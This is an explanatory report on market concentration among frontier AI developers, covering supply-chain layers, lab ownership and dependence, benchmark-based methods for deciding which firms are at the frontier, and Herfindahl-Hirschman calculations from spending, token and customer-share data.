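# Concentration in frontier AI development and the independence of the labs

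## The firms, the supply chain and the questions to settle

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Such models write text and software, analyse documents and images, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Companies that train their own frontier models are called frontier developers. There are few of them, and nearly all are American or Chinese. Some belong to large technology firms. Others, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have no corporate parent but rely on those large firms for money, computing power and customers. This raises two questions that people often confuse: how much of the field a few companies hold, and how far a lab without a parent can make its own decisions.

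The companies at the frontier change over time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is old by 2026, and even a large company drops out if it stops training new ones. The group of big technology firms changes less. "Platform company" here means a firm that controls cloud computing, devices, search or social networks, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Alibaba or Tencent.

### The four layers of supply

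The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, collected internal documents from five of these companies during 2024. Its staff used them in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which sorts the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, counts five because it treats data tools separately, while *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) counts three. Four layers are enough to follow a model from chip manufacturing to its users, but the meaning of a claim that a company "spans the whole supply chain" depends on which layers the writer counted.

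The supply chain starts with chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Developers need them both to train models on data and for inference, when the finished model answers its users. Nvidia and AMD design and sell such chips, and firms such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own. As of January 2025, according to FTC staff, outsiders could not buy those chips and could only rent time on them through the designer's cloud. Software also ties developers to Nvidia, because its programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips. By Nvidia's own estimate, four million developers were using CUDA in May 2023, which gives an idea of how much code developers would have to rework to switch to other chips.

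Cloud providers, the next link in the supply chain, build data centres, fill them with servers, connect and cool them, secure the electricity, and rent out the capacity. The industry calls chips and data-centre capacity together "compute". Most developers rent at least some of their compute because building their own cluster takes a lot of money up front, and Corrigan describes compute as typically the most expensive part of building an AI system. He also cites market research from February 2024 that gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google about two thirds of the world's cloud business. A Brookings opinion piece, *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), gives roughly the same share for January 2026. Corrigan's figure covers all cloud services, including payroll databases and video storage, so it is at best a rough guide to who holds the compute for AI.

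Model development has two stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a very large amount of text, images and other material. Meta used over 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) for Llama 3, released in April 2024. FTC staff estimated that this was equivalent to 112 million novels. Pre-training produces the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its answers. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model with a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, which often includes people's rankings of the model's answers.

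Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training. If a developer releases an "open-weight" model, whose weights anyone can download and run, other firms can skip pre-training and build on that model. This is one reason why companies offering an AI model greatly outnumber frontier developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the frontier models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected costs of $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. He had an interest in these estimates because his company was raising money to pay for such training.

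The last layer is the products through which people use a model. A developer can offer its own chatbot, place the model in a cloud provider's catalogue, or sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A platform company can also build the model into a product people already use, as Microsoft did with the Copilot functions in its office software and Google with the AI answers above its search results.

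A voice assistant that DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, built with Claude shows how the layers fit together. DoorDash reaches the model through Bedrock, Amazon's catalogue of models for cloud customers, which runs on Amazon's cloud. In November 2024 Amazon announced that Anthropic would train and run its future models on chips designed by Amazon. Anthropic supplies the model, and Amazon is involved in each of the other three layers.

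Google does not need other firms for cloud services, data or distribution. In May 2025, Corrigan found it in every layer of the supply chain, with its own chips, cloud, models, applications and the Android phone system, whereas Anthropic built models and applications and relied on others for most of the rest. The large firms have been expanding into more layers for two decades. Frost and colleagues found that the large listed American firms worked in two of five layers on average in the early 2000s, and in three to four by 2020–24. In February 2026, they placed OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier of model development but saw little sign of either in the markets for compute and cloud services, although both were adding capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

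AI as a whole involves far more than a dozen firms. Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, identified 1,246 companies in 32 economies that produce AI goods or services. The concentration is at the frontier, and a figure for the whole AI industry will hide it.

### Three kinds of developer

Frontier developers can be sorted first by whether a larger technology company owns them. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is a unit of Google, a platform company that supplies all its money, compute and route to users. xAI, which builds the Grok models, has a different kind of owner in SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded and controls. In a founder-controlled group like this, the founder's wishes count for more than the needs of an existing search or cloud business. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T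 debut on Wall Street*, calls it a "rocket-and-AI company".

OpenAI and Anthropic make up the remaining kind, the independent lab with platform investors. "Independent" means only that no larger technology company owns the lab, regardless of who has invested in it. A stock-market listing does not change the classification, so Anthropic remained an independent lab after its shares began trading in New York on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

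Chinese developers fit the same scheme. Alibaba, for one, builds its Qwen models inside a company that also sells cloud services and designs chips.

The ownership test misses deals in which a larger firm hires a start-up's leading staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. All three start-ups remained independent on paper, though they had lost most of what made them worth classifying.

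The kinds arose one after another as training grew more expensive. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then a start-up, reportedly for more than $500 million. In 2019 Microsoft instead invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, and by 2020 it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. The arrangement drew little public attention until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January 2023 the service had over 100 million users, most of whom paid nothing, and Corrigan cites an outside estimate that it cost about $700,000 a day to run. Microsoft agreed that January to invest a further $10 billion, partly as credits for its own cloud.

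Anthropic then took on two backers, Google and Amazon, where OpenAI had one. Google invested early in 2023 and promised more that October. Amazon made its first commitment, of $4 billion, the same year, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Both investors also sold the lab cloud services and built models that competed with Claude. In January 2024 the FTC ordered the five companies to explain these three partnerships, and its 2025 staff study is based on the documents they handed over.

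The documents partly explain why companies invested in AI labs instead of buying them or building their own models. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. Another company saw its partnership as a "bridge" through which it would learn to develop frontier models itself.

### Concentration, market power, control and dependence

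Corrigan writes that the 2023 deal brought OpenAI "under the sway of" Microsoft. He might mean that Microsoft could give OpenAI orders, or that OpenAI depended on Microsoft too much to leave. The two claims need different evidence.

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or a resource. By itself, it doesn't show market power or misconduct. Market power is the ability to profitably charge more, or offer worse terms, than competition would allow, because customers have no better alternative. Control is the legal power to decide a company's policy through votes, board seats or vetoes. A firm is dependent on another if it relies on that firm for inputs, money or customers and ending the reliance would be costly. Dependence can exist with or without control.

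A market can be highly concentrated without market power, control or dependence. In a hypothetical country, three labs sell all the AI models, each with a third of the sales. The models are equally good, customers can switch in a day, and any newcomer can rent the chips to train a competing model. No lab has market power, because one that doubled its price would lose all its customers within a week. No outsider controls the labs through votes, and no lab depends on a single supplier.

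Suppose one lab, Alder, signs a contract to rent all its computing from a single cloud company, and moving to another provider would take two years. The cloud company owns no shares in Alder and has no seat on its board, so Alder depends on it but still makes its own decisions. At a second lab, Birch, a retired founder keeps 60% of the votes but provides no money, chips or customers, so she controls the lab even though it doesn't depend on her.

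Market power is harder to isolate because it usually comes from others' dependence on a firm. Even a small supplier in a crowded market can have power over customers who have written their software around its API. The Brookings piece gives a mild example that did not require OpenAI to dominate any market: when OpenAI changed the access points for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

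Anthropic in November 2026 looks rather like Alder. Amazon and Google are major shareholders and cloud suppliers, but their stock carries no votes (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*). A company belonging to the founders holds just over half the votes (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Anthropic therefore depends on Amazon and Google, but neither controls it through its shares. Contracts can still give an investor influence that the share register doesn't show, and FTC staff found consultation rights in at least one of the partnerships they studied.

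Whether the large firms have market power in AI is disputed. Corrigan thinks they have the means and the motive to stifle rivals. In April 2024 the British competition authority, the CMA, said firms might do this by withholding critical inputs, steering customers' choices, or using partnerships to strengthen an existing position. It had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving six large technology firms, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships*.

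Frost and colleagues describe the giants as "engaged in fierce competition with each other", though they also cite research in which innovative industries begin with a fight for the market and end with few survivors. One FTC commissioner, Ferguson, thought his own staff's description of the layers useful but dissented from their chapter on possible effects, which he called speculation. His distinction between description and effects is a fairly good one, because people who disagree about market power can accept the same account of who supplies what. Most of the evidence gathered so far is about who supplies what.

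### The order of the questions

Six questions follow from all this, and the order matters because most of the answers rest on an earlier one.

1. Who is at the frontier? A market share means nothing until somebody has decided which firms to count, and leaving out one large developer inflates the share of every other.
2. How large are their shares? The answer will vary with the thing measured, since a firm can have many users and little revenue, or a great deal of compute and few users.
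3. Can newcomers catch up? If they can do so quickly and cheaply, high shares are no great worry. If they cannot, concentration begins to look like market power.
4. Who finances whom? This comes before control because it identifies the outsiders whose rights are worth looking up. It also shows how much of an investment returns to the investor as payment for computing.
5. Who controls whom? Here the evidence is legal: share classes, board seats, vetoes and the terms of contracts.
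6. Who reaches the users? A lab can be free of its investors in every vote and still find that most of its customers come through an investor's cloud, telephone or office software.

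## Deciding which firms are at the frontier

On one well-known index, two companies had a model within five points of the best one at the end of 2025, and seven had a model within ten. A writer can therefore make the frontier look concentrated or competitive by choosing the cutoff.

One way to decide whether a firm is at the frontier is to measure how far its score is from the best on an index that combines many tests. Another is to measure how much computing went into training, for which the EU and California have each written a threshold into law. A third is to count the months a firm needs to reach a score that the leader already has.

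### How the two indices turn many tests into one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. A single benchmark is a weak guide to the frontier, because the best models soon get nearly everything right and developers do not all test on the same benchmarks. Indices that combine many benchmarks are meant to reduce both problems.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from all the scores available. In the usual form of such a calculation, the share of a benchmark that a model should get right is

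1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the tasks right. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models took both tests and so link them.

The scale has no natural zero, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In mid-2026 the index drew on more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI ran some of them itself and took other results from developers and the benchmarks' creators.

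The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models itself and combines the scores into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. In version 4.3, from September 2026, agent tasks (multi-step work with software tools) made up 30% of the total, general knowledge and document work another 30%, and coding and scientific reasoning 20% each. Tests with private questions or answers carried 45% of the weight, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers.

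One component, Terminal-Bench 4.0, tests a model on 66 tasks completed by typing commands into a computer, and counts for 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, which gave Astra a 0.7-point lead in the total. Fable made up the difference on the other components, and both models scored 53 overall.

Because the Intelligence Index is an average, replacing an easy benchmark with a hard one lowers every score. The ECI estimates how hard the new benchmark is, so earlier scores usually shift only slightly.

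### Distance from the leader

Epoch AI's June 2026 table gives each model's release date, so firms can be compared at two dates on the same scale. The table below uses the best-scoring model each firm had released by the end of 2025 and by mid-June 2026. OpenAI led on both dates, with scores of 154.7 and 161.3. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) are Chinese developers.

| Firm | Best model, end of 2025 | Points behind | Best model, mid-June 2026 | Points behind |
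|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 0 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 7.6 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.6 | Kimi K2.6 | 9.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 9.8 | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.1 |
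| Zhipu | GLM-4.7 | 10.9 | GLM-5.2 | 8.6 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 21.7 | Muse Spark | 6.7 |

With a five-point margin, the frontier firms were OpenAI and Google at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026. With a ten-point margin, there were seven on each date, but by June 2026 Meta and Zhipu had replaced xAI and DeepSeek.

Three is the better count for the narrow group in late 2025, with Anthropic included. The narrow count for 2025 leaves Anthropic out by a tenth of a point, which is far less than the uncertainty in the scores. The range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 146.6 to 155.9, which included the leader's score. In version 4.0 of the other index, which ranked the models of late 2025, Opus 4.5 had 49 points, between GPT-5.2 with 50 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48, according to The Decoder.

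The latest table with scores for most of these firms is version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place with 53 and Meta had 48, so a five-point margin includes three firms. A point on this index is not worth the same as a point on the ECI, so the wide margin has to be set separately. A fifteen-point margin would add Zhipu and Moonshot, both with at least 42, and Alibaba, with 40, for a total of six. DeepSeek, with 36, would just miss the cutoff. Artificial Analysis gave no overall score for Google or xAI in that announcement, so both counts are minimums.

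This test measures capability directly, and anyone with access to a released model can run it. However, the margin is arbitrary, and the result depends on what the benchmarks cover. Raschka (2026) points out that version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text tasks, so it may underrate a model built mostly for Chinese or French users.

### Training compute

A developer knows how much compute it is using before a model is finished, and the figure doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. This makes compute useful to legislators, who have to tell companies in advance which duties will apply to them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

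Neither threshold is a good guide to who is at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral, a French developer, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train Mistral Large 2 in 2024, which is above the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 21 points higher on the ECI but is just below the threshold, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴. Moonshot and Zhipu are also stronger developers than Mistral, but their models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 used an estimated half of the threshold amount, roughly.

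California's compute threshold is no better at identifying the frontier. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are above it, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5 are below it. GPT-5 led the ECI for two months in 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Grok 3 used about a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 but scored slightly lower on the ECI, at 139.1 against 139.7.

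The figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative and has none for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. GPT-4, released in March 2023, still exceeds the EU threshold, though by June 2026 it was 35 points behind the leader.

### Months behind

A lag in months is easier to grasp than a gap in points, and it can be compared across indices with different scales. A firm's lag is the time between the release of its best model and the earlier release of the first rival model to reach the same score. Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 when it came out on 8 April 2026. OpenAI had passed that score with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, so Meta was four months behind. By the same method, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind, Qwen3.7-Max six, GLM-5.2 seven, and Grok 4.3 Beta and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at least eight.

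Ranking firms by lag gives a different order from ranking them by points. Kimi K2.6 has a lower score than GLM-5.2 but a shorter lag, because Moonshot released it two months earlier. A six-month limit on lag would include Moonshot and exclude Zhipu, even though Zhipu had the better model in June.

A firm's lag also depends on whether it is measured only at release or continuously afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro was two weeks behind when it appeared in February 2026. By mid-June Google had not improved on that score, and its lag had grown to more than four months. When lag is measured continuously, a firm looks weakest just before its next release.

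Group averages can't settle these cases, because a firm can be well ahead of its group or well behind it. In a comparison that ran at least to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average lag for open-weight models.

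For a study of concentration, distance on a single version of an index is the best of the three tests. A second index can serve as a check, and the lag in months can help with borderline firms. Compute is more useful for identifying companies that have the means to join the frontier than for deciding which are already there.

### Errors that change the count

Mixing scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index can move a firm by more than the entire range of scores among frontier firms. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 points in August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A month later, the same model scored 51 under version 4.3, which used harder tests. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 in September to 57 in late November because Artificial Analysis had by then moved to version 5.0.1, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. Even the small August revision, which corrected one test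 and changed the models that mark three others, raised the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 by 2.7 points.

The ECI also changes, though less. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. In the table above, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. Models separated by a point or less are best treated as tied.

Developers' own comparison tables need even more care, because the developer picks the tests, the rivals and the settings. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest, so a company that ran its own model at the highest setting and an equally capable rival model at the lowest could produce a 14-point gap. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the ECI that includes its own private benchmarks, and hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, warns that the internal scores are not directly comparable with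 the public ones. The public ECI partly shares the problem, because some of its inputs are scores that developers reported for their own models.

Unreleased models don't belong in the count, since outsiders can't buy them or test them freely. Released models can also become unavailable. Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index with 60 points in mid-June 2026, but nobody could use it at the time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The best available model was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44, which put it 16 points behind Fable 5 and 12 behind Claude Opus 4.8.

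The last error is counting models instead of firms. The top six entries in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the index dated 31 May, come from three companies. Three of the entries are GPT-5.5 at different effort settings, and two are versions of Claude Opus.

### Where each firm stands

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong on any list of frontier firms. Google was the weakest of the three in June 2026, but it had led the ECI as recently as December 2025.

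Meta was outside the ten-point margin at the end of 2025 and back inside it by April 2026. xAI fell outside it in June and returned within weeks. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found xAI, Moonshot, Meta and Zhipu all less than ten points behind the leader, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 three points behind Claude Fable 5. Alibaba was inside the ten-point margin on all three dates.

DeepSeek is a borderline case. It was within ten points on the ECI at the end of 2025 but no longer in June 2026. In September it was 17 points behind on the Intelligence Index.

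Xiaomi, the phone maker, is harder to place. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the scores for 7 June, gives its MiMo-V2.5-Pro 53.8 points, slightly more than xAI or DeepSeek but below the leader's 61.4. In September the same model scored 26, on the harder tests and against newer rivals. Its place depends on whether a newer Xiaomi model has caught up. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was ahead of Xiaomi in June, so a list of only the best-known firms can leave out a higher-scoring one.

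Mistral is not at the frontier. Its Medium 3 model was 19 points behind on the ECI at the end of 2025. Raschka recorded a score of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4 on 2 November 2026, under version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 later that month under a minor revision of that version, but the revision can't explain a gap of about 30 points.

Based on evidence from June to September 2026, eight developers are at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. DeepSeek and Xiaomi are borderline cases.

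### Who has held the lead

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. Epoch AI counts a new leader whenever a model's estimated score exceeds the previous best by any amount, and says that several of these leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

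The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but the new leading model often came from the same company as the old one. Four OpenAI models (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro) led in succession between April and November 2025, so OpenAI led for seven months. The seven-week median measures how long a single model leads, and it greatly understates how long a company can stay in front.

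The release dates and scores show three companies taking turns in the lead. Anthropic led with Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro that November, and OpenAI for most of the remaining time. On the Intelligence Index, Anthropic led in August 2026 and shared first place with OpenAI in early September. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* then ranks Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, first, with a score of 57.6. In November OpenAI's newest release reached second place, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

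Rapid turnover among three companies is evidence that none of them can count on keeping the lead, but much weaker evidence that a fourth could take it. Meta's return in 2026 and Moonshot's three-point gap in July show that other firms can get close, but up to June 2026 none of them had led the ECI.

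## Measuring how concentrated the market is

Eight frontier developers could split the market almost evenly, or one of them could hold nearly all of it. To measure concentration, an analyst defines the market, chooses a unit for measuring share, calculates each firm's share and combines the shares into one figure. Most disagreements come from the choice of market and unit, which can change the result by more than a thousand points.

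### From a market to an index

Defining a market means deciding which products customers treat as substitutes. Competition authorities imagine that one company owns every product in a proposed market and raises prices slightly, usually by 5%. If enough customers would switch to other products to make the increase unprofitable, the proposed market is too narrow and should include those products. The test is hard to apply to AI models because prices and models change every few weeks.

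The right unit for measuring concentration depends on the question. Revenue shows who earns money from models, and tokens show whose models do the most work. Counts of users or paying firms show reach, and compute shows who has the capacity to train and run the next models.

The simplest summary is the three-firm share, which adds up the shares of the three largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every firm:

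HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s is a firm's percentage share of the market. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, a threshold that falls between the scores for five equal firms and six.

The previous guidelines set the threshold for "highly concentrated" at 2,500, and some writers still use it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), an economics paper on model prices, estimates that the HHI for the business of running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. The paper labels the latest value "moderately concentrated", but it is highly concentrated under the current guidelines. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over the same period. These shares are estimates based on proxies, not data on actual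 sales volumes, so the direction is more reliable than the exact values.

### A worked example

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, publishes the most detailed shares of business spending on models. For Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, the firm surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025. They put Anthropic at 40% of spending, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, which makes a three-firm share of 88%. The other 12% went to Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller suppliers. The three largest firms contribute

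40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% adds almost nothing to the HHI if dozens of suppliers share it, and 144 points if one firm has all of it. The HHI is therefore between 2,770 and 2,914.

The treatment of the remaining companies matters more when their combined share is large. *CDSFA Stochastic Frontier Analysis Approach to Revenue Modeling* (2016), a paper on cloud data centres, squares a 35.9% share for "others" as if it were a single company. This adds nearly 1,300 points to the index, more than doubling it.

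Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the company it ranks first, and discloses this with an asterisk. Its market share estimates are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's revenue. The report puts 2025 spending on model APIs at $12.5 billion, and Anthropic's 40% share of that would be $5 billion. But Anthropic's revenue from all its customers worldwide was about $4.6 billion that year, according to documents that Bloomberg saw. Either the market was smaller than Menlo thought or Anthropic's share was lower.

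Another venture capital firm's survey from about the same time, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, gives OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending, twice Menlo's figure. OpenAI alone would then contribute 3,136 points. The two surveys disagree about who leads, but both put the market far above 1,800.

Even two reports by the same firm may not be comparable. In Menlo's mid-2025 edition, Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9% and DeepSeek 1%, for an HHI of at least 2,131. These shares measured usage, whereas the December shares measured spending, so it is unclear how much of the apparent rise of more than 600 points in half a year was real.

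### Widening the market

Menlo leaves out AI features built into existing software, which would include much of Google's use of Gemini in its own products. If Google's in-house use were worth a quarter of the market Menlo measured, the total would grow from 100 to 125 and Google's part from 21 to 46. Google would then have 36.8% of the wider market, Anthropic 32% and OpenAI 21.6%, and the three would contribute 2,845 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index instead of 2,770.

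Now suppose the extra quarter came from companies running many small developers' open-weight models on their own machines. Every existing share would shrink by a fifth, and the three leaders' contribution to the index would fall to about 1,770. The same amount of extra use can raise or lower the index, depending on which developers' models are used.

Those amounts are invented, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the actual compute used by five American labs, including labs inside platform companies. At the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, the estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta and 0.62 million for xAI. If the market contains only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the HHI is about 3,840. Adding the Google and Meta labs lowers it to about 2,220.

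The estimates are rough, particularly for Google, whose range is 1.0 to 2.5 million. Using the top of Google's range and leaving the others unchanged raises the index only to about 2,450. A bigger problem is that any market limited to five firms has an HHI of at least 2,000, so this one would count as highly concentrated whatever their shares. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the five labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If so, their shares of a market for all AI compute would be at most half as large, and together they would contribute no more than about 555 points to its HHI.

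The best evidence for open-weight models is developer traffic. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that lets software send requests to models from many developers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives shares of the tokens the gateway handled in July 2026: Anthropic 29.8%, DeepSeek about 25%, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%. These four contribute about 1,790 points to the index, and the remaining developers could raise it to at most 2,020. Excluding the open-weight labs, which had 36% of the tokens, would raise Anthropic's share to 47% and the index to at least 2,850.

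Open-weight models belong in the market if customers would switch to them from closed models. Vercel argues that DeepSeek's cheap models and Anthropic's Claude Opus never competed, because buyers decide how capable a model they need before comparing prices. But in Vercel's July data, two newer open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, began to replace closed models for some work, and the open-weight share of spending more than doubled to 8.6%. The two kinds of model are becoming substitutes for demanding work, so a market definition from early 2026 that excludes open-weight models may already be too narrow.

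### Tokens, dollars and customers

Anthropic handled 30% of the gateway's tokens in July but accounted for 65% of the spending. The HHI measured by spending is at least 4,430, more than twice the HHI measured by tokens. Anthropic's average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other developers combined. Vercel values every request at list price, so its spending figures overstate what customers with discounts pay.

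Token shares are also unstable. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. By 22 August the open-weight share had reached 62%, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). A few large customers could probably cause swings like these by changing their default model.

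OpenRouter, a similar gateway, publishes rankings that economists often use because sales data are private. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that two DeepSeek models had over half of open-weight traffic in late 2024, but that about a year later no single open-weight model had more than a quarter. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that Google's models on OpenRouter were on average much cheaper than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which is another reason not to treat token shares as shares of spending.

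Both gateways attract customers who want to move between models. Switching models on Vercel's gateway takes a one-line code change. A bank that contracts directly with OpenAI would not appear in the data, so gateway figures probably overstate how readily the average customer switches. Menlo also lists OpenRouter among its investments.

Ramp, an American company that handles business expenses, tracks the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer. In November 2025 OpenAI was well ahead, with 34.8% (Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*). In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time, by 34.4% to 32.3% (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026)).

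These percentages are not market shares, so they should not be squared to measure concentration. A firm that pays two developers counts twice, and one that pays none still counts in the total. Ramp's lead economist found that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier (Kharazian, 2026). Ramp's count also gives a firm that spends $20 a month the same weight as one that spends $2 million (The Decoder, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, 2026). Customers who get Gemini as part of a larger Google subscription may not show up under AI spending.

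Open-weight labs accounted for 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in June 2026, but Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that demand for cheaper models had not visibly reduced the share of firms paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp leaves open whether use of these models will stay confined to the firms that use AI most intensively.

Consumer use is the hardest to turn into market shares. In November 2026 OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026)). That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users, but calculating a market share would require equivalent counts for Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. An early study, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), compared visits to chatbot websites, but this method misses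 phone apps and assistants inside other products, which matter far more now than they did in 2023.

Download counts are a poor substitute for user counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked downloads of open models up to September 2025 and found that concentration began to fall steeply in early 2024. OpenAI ranks high in those data because of CLIP, which analyses images, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, but neither competes with a frontier model.

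### Checking revenue figures

Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue in autumn 2026 ranged from about $50 billion to nearly $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the lower figure on 8 October. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a partisan site's account of Wall Street Journal reporting, attributes the gap to sales that OpenAI's partners had counted in full. The higher figure also circulated as OpenAI's forecast for the end of the year, which made it easy to confuse the forecast with actual revenue. The same account put the figure at still about $50 billion at the end of November.

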